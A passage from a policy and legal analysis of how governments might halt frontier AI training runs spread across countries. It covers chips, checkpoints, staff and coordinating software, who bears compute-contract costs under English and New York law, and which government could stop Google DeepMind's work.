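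B has a quarter of the chips but three-quarters of the researchers, so an order to stop work there might do more harm than an order to switch off machines. People need to monitor a frontier run. During the *Gemini 2.5* run, about 4.5 per cent of the steps were repeats or reversals that engineers made while tracking down problems with the model. If the people who understand Pellworth's run are all in B, the chips in A might keep running until the first serious fault and then stop for weeks. If A's 1,000 researchers include a capable team, B's order would do much less harm.

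A comes closest to being able to end the run, because it has most of the chips and may also have the software that coordinates all of them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 under a single program that could monitor the whole system. If Pellworth's equivalent is in A, switching it off stops a synchronous run everywhere, including on the 40,000 chips abroad. Those chips can resume only if somebody outside A has a checkpoint, a copy of the program and the skill to restart it. B may have all three. In that case, the run can continue at two-fifths of its former speed whatever A does on its own territory, and A has to use its legal power over the parent company to go further.

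If the synchroniser in Decoupled DiLoCo shuts down, each learner can keep training its own copy of the model, but nothing combines the copies, so one run becomes several smaller and slower ones. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, so an order that mentioned only AI chips would not apply to it.

### What a halt order has to cover

A government that wants to halt a run has to deal with the chips, the checkpoints, the staff and the coordinating software. An order that covers only one of them has a limited effect:

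| The order covers only | Effect on the run | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the state | Slows it by the site's share | Local checkpoints, and staff who can help the other sites |
| Checkpoints in the state | Almost none while other sites have copies | Everything else |
| Staff in the state | Little at first, perhaps a lot after a serious fault | Chips that keep running unattended |
| Coordinating software in the state | Stops a synchronous run, or splits a loosely connected one | A copy of the model at each site |
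| Sending weights or corrections abroad | Separates the state's chips from the rest | Two or more slower runs |

The last row describes an export ban. If A imposed one and did nothing else, Pellworth could continue at home on 60,000 chips.

An order also has to describe the training run, not just a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommended that governments track chips more closely than data centres, because many linked data centres can in effect act as one. A rule against using more than 50,000 chips in one data centre to train a model might cover Pellworth's site in A but would miss the sites in B and C, although they were working on the same model.

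If B wants to stop its chips from training but keep a finished model running for its hospitals, it can't simply switch off the power, because that would stop both. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The limit would be high enough for users' questions and the model's answers but too low for exchanging training corrections. Newer training methods make such a limit harder to set because they exchange less data. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, conventional training required 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo, a newer method, required 0.84. B would probably also have to send inspectors to check what the chips were doing.

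## Who bears the cost when a halt makes a compute contract illegal?

Developers rent much of their compute under multi-year contracts, and a halt order does not by itself cancel the payments. Either the developer pays for chips it can't use as planned, or the supplier loses income it expected. The contract's wording usually determines which of them bears the loss, and the outcome under that wording can depend on which company received the order.

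### What a developer owes

A compute contract reserves a number of chips for one customer over a fixed term. The customer usually owes minimum payments even if the chips sit idle.

Anthropic's filings for its share offering show how large these promises can be. The amended version of November 2026 lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. They include at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses their chips, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

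| Supplier | Minimum payments | Contract runs until |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Its contracts with another supplier, SpaceXAI, are easier to leave because either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But they will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so the notice period alone could cost more than $9 billion.

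Anthropic's own customers have made much weaker commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. If a government halted a finished model, the income from it could stop at once while the bills continued. Some of the further financing Google has offered Anthropic also depends on revenue targets, Zinner notes, so a long halt could cut off that funding too.

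### Two contracts with CoreWeave

The American company CoreWeave rents AI chips to developers. Its first contract with OpenAI was worth $11.9 billion over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI* (2025). CoreWeave (2025) announced that the total had reached about $22.4 billion by September 2025.

CoreWeave has published its general terms with two customers, in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, and CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023. New York law governs both. Each has a force majeure clause that excuses failures caused by government action, but the two clauses work differently:

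| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the clause excuses | Either company, but not from its duty to pay | Only CoreWeave |
| When fees stop if CoreWeave can't provide the chips | At once | After a period that CoreWeave has not disclosed |
| When the customer may cancel | After 30 days | After an undisclosed period |
| What the customer owes if it defaults | Undisclosed, less what CoreWeave earns by reselling the servers | All remaining fees, less resale revenue |

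Suppose the US government forbids OpenAI to train a model, but CoreWeave can still keep the chips running. CoreWeave is performing its side of the contract, so OpenAI owes the full price. If the government instead orders CoreWeave to shut the chips down, the contract lets CoreWeave suspend the service to obey a regulator with authority over it. OpenAI's fees then stop, unless the suspension results solely from OpenAI's own breach of the contract, which could include breaking the law. The training run ends in both cases, but when the fees stop, CoreWeave bears the loss instead of OpenAI.

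OpenAI might prefer that a halt order go to CoreWeave, while CoreWeave would want it to go to OpenAI. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported $66.8 billion of expected revenue under customer contracts, which it will earn only if it delivers the service.

A change-of-law clause specifies who pays, and whether anyone may cancel, if a new law forbids the planned use or makes it more expensive. Neither contract contains one in its published text, but one could appear in the passages CoreWeave withheld or in the order form for each purchase, which overrides the general terms.

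### Illegality at the place of performance

English law offers three main ways out of a contract after a halt. Illegality is the narrowest because it depends on where the contract requires a party to act.

In *Ralli Brothers v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), London merchants had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona and agreed to pay half the freight on arrival. Spain then capped freight on jute below the agreed rate. The shipowners sued in England for the difference and lost. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to make a payment in Spain that Spanish law forbade.

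The rule doesn't protect a company merely because its home country forbids it to perform. In *Kleinwort v Ungarische Baumwolle* (1939), a Hungarian company owed money in London, and Hungarian exchange controls stopped it from paying without permission. The Court of Appeal held that it still owed the money, because payment was lawful in London.

When President Reagan froze Libyan assets held by American banks, including those at their foreign branches, Bankers Trust held more than $131 million for the Libyan Arab Foreign Bank in a London account. In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* (1987), an English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and the bank could pay in London without doing anything illegal in New York.

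The EU's Rome I Regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit, has a similar but more flexible rule. Under Article 9(3), a court may give effect to the overriding mandatory rules of another country where the parties must perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. Overriding mandatory rules are laws that a country considers crucial to its public interests. The court also considers the rules' purpose and the consequences of applying them.

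The EU Court of Justice explained the limits of Article 9(3) in *Nikiforidis* (2016). Greece had cut the pay of its public employees, including a teacher at a Greek school in Nuremberg. Because he worked in Germany under German law, a German court could not apply the Greek pay cut under that article. It could consider the cut only as a fact, and only if German law made that fact relevant. A developer would be in much the same position as Greece if its home state halted its training but its contract concerned a data centre in another country.

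### Frustration

Under English law, an event frustrates a contract if it makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed and neither party is at fault. Frustration ends the contract automatically and permanently, even if the event is temporary.

Delay and extra expense rarely release a party from a contract. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), builders agreed to build 78 houses in eight months. A labour shortage stretched the work to 22 months and they lost money, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held them to the agreed price.

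*National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981) is closer to a halted compute contract. A tenant had a ten-year lease on a warehouse when the local council closed the only access road for about 20 months. The tenant couldn't use the building but still owed the rent, because the closure would last only a sixth of the lease and about three years would remain after the road reopened.

A company also can't rely on an event it caused to get out of a contract. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company had five trawlers, one of them hired, that each needed a licence to use a type of net. The Canadian government granted three licences, and the company used them for other boats. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Canada, decided that the company's own choice had prevented it from using the hired trawler, so it still had to pay for the hire.

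A halt order might limit the number of chips a developer may use for training. If the developer then kept its own chips training and idled the rented ones, the supplier could point to that choice and demand payment.

### Force majeure and a refused offer

English law has no general rule of force majeure, so a company can rely on it only if the contract includes a force majeure clause. These clauses often require the company to make reasonable efforts to overcome the obstacle first.

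In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided how far those efforts must go. MUR had agreed to ship bauxite each month from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made timely dollar payments difficult. MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any loss from converting them, but MUR refused.

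The arbitrators and two of the three Court of Appeal judges found for RTI because accepting euros would have solved the problem without harming MUR. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the contract entitled MUR to dollars. Unless a contract clearly provides otherwise, reasonable efforts do not include accepting something different from what it promised. The judges also wanted a rule that businesses could apply without arguing over whether a substitute was just as good.

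Suppose a compute contract excuses a developer from paying if a new law prevents it from training at a specified data centre. The supplier offers equally fast chips in another country where training is still legal. After *RTI*, the developer could refuse the offer and still be excused from paying. *RTI* would not help a customer with OpenAI's terms, because those terms do not excuse payment for chips the supplier has made available.

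### New York's rules

New York courts also interpret force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink couldn't get the liability insurance its lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator because the lease's force majeure clause did not mention insurance and the parties could have foreseen the problem. Since June 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that a halt order was unforeseeable.

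A clause excusing performance may cover more than formal orders. In *Harriscom Svenska v. Harris* (1993), American officials pressed a radio maker to stop selling for the Iranian market, and it voluntarily agreed. The Second Circuit still excused it from supplying a Swedish distributor because their contract covered government interference. A developer that delays a model at a government's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, might benefit from similar wording, but one that pauses on its own initiative would not.

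If the contract has no suitable clause, a company can plead impracticability, meaning that an unexpected event has made its own performance unreasonably difficult. Under section 264 of the Second Restatement of Contracts, which is not binding, a domestic or foreign government order can excuse a company that cannot practicably perform because it has to obey the order, provided the company was not at fault. Under section 269, a temporary obstacle normally suspends the duty to perform until the obstacle ends, an option that the English doctrine of frustration does not offer.

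American law also recognises frustration of purpose, which can excuse a party when an event destroys its main reason for making the contract. A temporary closure seldom qualifies. In 2021 a federal judge in New York held the clothing chain Gap liable for rent on a Manhattan store that pandemic orders had temporarily closed.

### A ban on training and a ban on paying

Suppose a developer in state A rents chips in state C, and only A orders a halt. The supplier must keep the chips available, which C still allows, and the developer must pay for them. The developer never promised the supplier that it would train a model, so a ban on training does not prevent either company from performing the contract.

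The developer would have a better argument if A also banned payments to the supplier. Section 264 covers foreign orders, so a New York court might suspend the debt until the ban ended. But in *Allied Bank v. Banco Credito Agricola* (1985), the Second Circuit held Costa Rican banks liable for debts payable in New York even though their own government had suspended such payments. If A were the United States, a New York court would have to apply the federal ban.

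Under English law, the place of payment would matter most. If the contract required payment in C, the developer would still owe the money, as Kleinwort's Hungarian debtor did in London. A could punish the developer for paying, and a court in C could give judgment against it for not paying. A blocking statute in C could add a separate penalty. The Dutch court in the Sensor case left a company with a similar choice over its geophones.

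Where the supplier sues also matters. Judges in A would apply A's payment ban whatever law governed the contract. A supplier might win in C but be unable to collect because all the developer's money was in A, where the courts would not help.

### Nine months at $1 billion a year

Suppose Pellworth Inc. signs a new contract with the data-centre operator in C for $1 billion a year over five years. At $2 per chip per hour, this would pay for about 57,000 chips. The contract requires payment in C and has the same force majeure terms as OpenAI's. At the start of the third year, A forbids the whole Pellworth group from training models for nine months. B and C issue no orders, and the operator keeps the chips available.

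Pellworth owes $750 million for those nine months. Under English law, its illegality argument fails because C permits both the service and the payment. Its frustration argument fails because the halt covers 15 per cent of the contract term, slightly less than the share of the lease lost in *Panalpina*, and 27 months remain afterwards. The force majeure clause does not excuse payment. New York law leads to the same result, because A has not made paying impracticable and Pellworth can use the chips again after the halt.

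A change-of-law clause could change the result under either law, but only if it covers A's laws as well as C's. The table is based on a clause that stops the fees whenever A forbids training or payment.

| A's order | Change-of-law clause? | English law | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | Pellworth pays $750 million on time | The same |
| No training | Yes | Pellworth pays nothing for the nine months | The same |
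| No training or payments | No | Pellworth still owes $750 million on time in C | A court might let Pellworth pay after the halt |
| No training or payments | Yes | Pellworth pays nothing for the nine months | The same |

The parties could also agree to add nine months to the end of the contract. Pellworth would then pay the same $750 million later, but for chips more than five years old.

Even without a clause, Pellworth would not have to lose the whole amount. A has banned only training, so Pellworth could use the chips to serve customers with its finished models. It could also rent them to another company with the operator's permission, which both CoreWeave contracts require. If Pellworth recovered 60 per cent of the rent in these ways, the halt would cost it $300 million.

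Refusing to pay would probably be worse. Under terms like Meta's, the operator could cancel the contract and demand the remaining $3 billion, less what it earned by selling the servers. Default would be cheaper for Pellworth than waiting only if the servers sold for more than $2.25 billion, and even then Pellworth would lose the chips for good.

### Who should take the risk?

An operator can usually find another customer for idle chips more easily than a developer can. Some operators also have a backup buyer. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave capacity that other customers do not use, through 2032, under a contract valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

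But the developer knows more about its model and can do more to prevent a halt, for example by testing the model earlier or improving its security. If the operator bore the whole loss, the developer would have less reason to take those precautions, and the operator would charge a higher rent. A sensible clause might split the rent during a halt and require the operator to look for another customer. With an even split, Pellworth and the operator would each initially bear $375 million of the loss, and they would share whatever a new customer paid.

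Pellworth owes the same rent whether or not it obeys A, so the rent need not give it a reason to defy the order. Its incentive to disobey comes from the value of the model it could be training. The contract may affect C's decision more. If A asked C to shut the chips down as well, C's order would stop Pellworth's payments and leave the local operator with a loss of up to $750 million. C might agree only if A compensated the operator.

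## Which government could stop Google DeepMind's frontier work?

The United States could probably stop nearly all of Google DeepMind's frontier work within a day if it had a law that covered training. Britain could stop the work in London, but Google could continue in California. "Google DeepMind" is a brand that covers staff and equipment in several companies, and the British company with the DeepMind name owns almost nothing that a training run needs.

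### The company behind the name

DeepMind Technologies Limited dates from September 2010, according to Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, and Google bought it in 2014. Its direct owner is another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Google LLC and Alphabet Inc., both American, are higher in the ownership chain. DeepMind Technologies has only one share, so its owner can pass any shareholder resolution alone.

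DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that the company does research for the rest of its group. Other group companies paid it £1,325 million for research, which was its entire turnover. They also employed its workforce and charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. Google LLC promised in writing to support it financially for at least another year.

DeepMind Technologies had two directors. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, an unofficial listing, gives their countries of residence as Ireland and the United States. A British halt order addressed to this company would bind a business that has no employees of its own and whose two directors live abroad. The accounts do not name the companies that employ the researchers. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names Google UK Limited as the employer in an earlier union case,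 but that does not prove that it employs DeepMind's scientists. Britain could avoid the problem by addressing its order to anyone in the country who works on the model.

The company does not own the chips either. At the end of 2024 its physical assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fittings. It had already written off the full £709,000 cost of its computing equipment.

Its energy use also suggests that it does not train frontier models on hardware it controls. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would power about 600 chips, with nothing left to heat or light the offices. Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model was 10,000 chips. But the energy total covers only operations that DeepMind Technologies controls, so another Google company could still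 run a large data centre in Britain.

The accounts also do not show who owns the Gemini models. A company that pays for contract research usually owns the results, which would mean that DeepMind's customers elsewhere in the group hold the rights.

Britain could most easily reach the company's tax refunds. The British tax authorities owed it about £212 million at the end of 2024. Most of its other assets were debts owed to it by group companies. These figures may have changed since, and the 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*.

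### Bids for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control before they sold the company. The two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises a 2019 magazine profile. An ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI as versatile as a person) that DeepMind created.

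DeepMind's managers later spent years seeking a separate legal structure. One proposal used a form common among non-profit groups. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had called off the talks that April.

If those talks had given a London board ownership of the weights, Britain could have sent a halt order to the people with the final say. The earlier agreement would help much less, because a contract between Google and DeepMind can limit Google's actions but gives neither company a defence against a government order.

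In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI lab in California. The merger created the Google DeepMind brand, but the British company's directors reported that it did not affect the company's operations.

### Who runs Gemini now?

In June 2025 Google named Koray Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, and he stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer. Reuters reported that he would move from London to California. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that oversight of Gemini moved with him.

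Google announced a bigger change on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab, including Gemini model development and frontier research, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (9to5Google, 2026). In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers (2026) thought the announcement changed little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

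Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. But according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), many of the people leading Gemini are now together in Mountain View.

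Both accounts can be accurate, since a lab can keep most of its leaders in London while the person who directs its main model works in California. Kavukcuoglu's location matters more for a halt, because American authorities could serve him with an order at his office and prosecute him if he ignored it.

The later evidence is mixed. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 AI responsibility staff out of DeepMind and into its lobbying and public policy department. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. On 24 November, Alessi's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (2026) announced that Google planned to buy 6 Pancras Square. The purchase is good evidence that Google will keep many people in London, but not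 that they will decide when to train the next Gemini.

### Staff, chips and weights

DeepMind probably has a much smaller share of its staff in London than Pellworth has in B. DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a planned union vote would cover 1,200 employees in London. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing WIRED, puts the number at roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles. The higher figure would be a fifth of DeepMind's workforce, whereas Pellworth has three-quarters of its staff in B.

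The union figures may leave out many people. If 1,200 employees accounted for the whole £1,012 million that group companies charged DeepMind Technologies in 2024, they would have cost an average of £843,000 each. Leading AI researchers can earn that much, but an average that high suggests the charge also covered other staff or costs.

Less is clear about the equipment:

| | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
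|---|---|---|
| Chips | Google trained Gemini 2.5 at several nearby sites, and a much smaller test model across four American regions | Which countries host the largest runs |
| Weights | Google Cloud offers finished Gemini models from data centres on several continents | Where Google keeps checkpoints of a model in training |
| Control of a run | One program could monitor the whole Gemini 2.5 run, and Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini | Which engineers can cancel a job, and from which offices |

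Google opened a British data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025 and said it would help meet demand for services such as Search, Maps and Google Cloud. Britain had only 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute. That figure is old and covers computing in general, so it gives only a rough idea of Britain's share of AI chips.

Even if a frontier run used British chips, Google could probably finish it without them. Suppose they did 2 per cent of the computing and the run had 60 days left. Losing them would add about 29 hours, and they would have to be doing half of the computing for their loss to double the remaining time.

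### Four possible halts

Suppose Google is 60 days from finishing a new Gemini model. Nearly all the training chips are in the United States, and staff there can operate them without London. Each order is lawful in the country that issues it. An American halt on training covers the whole group, while a British one covers only work done in Britain. The table shows the likely effects if neither government changes its order:

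| Case | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US halts | Training stops everywhere | London works on older or smaller models | Google has no new frontier model |
| Only Britain halts | London staff stop, but the run continues | California takes over London's tasks | Google finishes the model, and frontier jobs leave London |
| The US bans release and foreign access; Britain bans training until it has inspected the model | Release and London's work stop, but California keeps training | British inspectors still have no access | Google finishes the model but cannot release it |
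| Britain halts, and the US orders Google to continue | London stops, and California continues | Google moves the work, with American help | Google finishes the model without London |

### Only the United States halts

Google's managers in California could stop the run and end London's access without waiting for a vote in the British company. That company's directors would be free to cooperate.

The American government's weakest point is its legal authority, since existing powers barely cover training in the United States. A letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic would cut off London's researchers, about a fifth of DeepMind's staff, while American citizens in Mountain View kept training the model.

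Google DeepMind's London operation could not easily continue alone under a full American halt. The British company cost £1,114 million to run in 2024, or about £93 million a month, and its only customers were other Alphabet companies. If they stopped paying, the British government would have to cover these costs to save the project. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would add $144 million a month, and the researchers would still need a copy of the model weights.

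### Only Britain halts

Google might first notice the loss of its London engineers at night in California. When it is 1 a.m. there, it is 9 a.m. in London, so London staff can watch a training run while their American colleagues sleep. Staff in California could organise their own night shift within days, but a fault that only a London specialist understood could cause a longer delay.

Britain's order has no direct effect on people or machines in California. Google's position would also improve with time. Britain's emergency regulations last for 30 days at most, so ministers would soon have to renew them or find another legal basis. Over a year, Google could hire replacements and transfer willing researchers to Mountain View. Many of them would meet the usual requirement for an American company-transfer visa, which is a year of employment abroad. Britain can forbid frontier research on its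 soil, but it would have great difficulty stopping researchers from leaving.

Ministers could instead order Alphabet to halt worldwide and threaten its British business if it refused. Alphabet could obey without breaking American law, but the threat would have to be very large. Google has pledged to spend up to $205 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to The Straits Times. DeepMind Technologies' turnover in 2024 was about $1.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of that. Britain would probably have to threaten Google's search and advertising business, and ministers might not want to disrupt services that most voters use.

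### Both halt on different terms

In the third case, the United States lets Google train the model but forbids the company to release it or give foreign persons access to it. Britain forbids London staff to work on the model until the AI Security Institute has inspected it. Google can obey both orders at first by training the model in California and keeping London staff away from it.

Britain's condition for restarting is the weak point, because the institute's British inspectors are foreign persons under American law and Google can't show them the model without an American licence. The June order against Anthropic had already interrupted the institute's work once. A pause that Britain meant to last a week could therefore last months.

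Britain cannot solve this alone, because even if it dropped the inspection, the London researchers would still need American permission to use the model. If the United States licensed both the inspectors and the researchers, Britain could finish its tests and let work resume. The two governments might agree on a request as modest as a licence for a few dozen inspectors, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

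### Britain halts and the United States orders Google to continue

The US government might want a new Gemini model for its armed forces. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. If Britain then stopped DeepMind's work in London, Google could still obey both governments by finishing the model in California.

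A true conflict would arise if Britain ordered Alphabet to stop worldwide, or if the United States required work that only the London team could do. Alphabet would probably follow the American order, because its headquarters and senior managers are in the United States and its training chips are assumed to be there too. Staff in London would be more likely to obey Britain, and Google DeepMind could split along national lines, as Dresser did over the pipeline.

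The main weakness of the American order is that Washington can require Google to keep working on the model, but researchers can resign. Those in London could also refuse because continuing would be a crime, and some might welcome a reason to stop. Union supporters there told Steinhorn that they want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that lets armed forces automate killing. Over the following months, the United States could offer visas to researchers willing to move, and Google could offer them more money.

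### How much leverage does London give Britain?

The best argument for British leverage is that DeepMind's London researchers are hard to replace. The employees and the former employee Steinhorn interviewed agreed, and she writes that the company worries so much about losing staff that it has not laid anyone off in years. New recruits may struggle to catch up because the models change quickly. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union before she resigned, argued that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. A British halt would have much the same effect as a strike, except that staff who wanted to keep working could not legally do so.

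Google has a lot in Britain besides DeepMind. It employs about 7,000 people there, according to Good News For The UK's *Google UK signs agreement allowing Prospect union to access workplaces* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. It has offices it could not sell quickly, and it hopes to win the government as a customer. In December 2025 ministers and DeepMind signed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Under it, the AI Security Institute gets priority access to DeepMind's frontier models, and Google explores a version of Gemini for government departments. Early access could help Britain spot a dangerous model and raise it with Google before the public had heard of it.

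The memorandum gives Britain little leverage, however. It is voluntary, not legally binding, and lasts for 36 months. Even this British agreement with the lab is with a Californian company, Google LLC of Mountain View, which the document calls "Google DeepMind". Hassabis signed it as chief executive, a post that Google did not fill when he gave it up.

Google may also depend less on London than union supporters believe. Several of the office's best-known scientists left in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic, and David Silver founded a company that raised $1.1 billion. Despite these departures, Google said by August that it had begun training Gemini 4. Losing more than a thousand people at once would be far worse, but many of Gemini's leaders now work in California and could reorganise the project.

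Using this leverage would also hurt Britain. The AI Now Institute cites a calculation that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. If a halt led Google to move frontier research abroad, Britain would lose much of its leverage. Its influence would be greatest in the first few weeks, before Google had replaced any staff. It could use that time to ask for something limited, such as an inspection or a change to the model's safeguards. Demanding that Google abandon the model would give the company a strong reason to move the work.

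The institute notes that DeepMind's founders sold to Google partly because they needed its computing power. A British government that wanted to keep frontier research going without Google would need much more computing power than they did.

### Hassabis looks to Washington

Hassabis wants the United States to take the lead. In July 2026, while still chief executive, he proposed an American standards body that could test the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the body, and it would answer to the US government.

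At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, developers could later be required to pass them before selling a frontier model in the United States, wherever they were based. Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, other AI companies and European officials, and hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

Hassabis's plan for a coordinated slowdown would remove one of Google's main reasons to resist a halt. If Britain stopped DeepMind alone, Anthropic and OpenAI could use the time to get ahead, but under the plan they would have to slow down too. However, unless Britain negotiated a role for itself, it would have to rely on an American body to decide when a lab headquartered in London should slow down. Most of that body's board would be independent experts, alongside representatives of industry, government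 and open-source developers.
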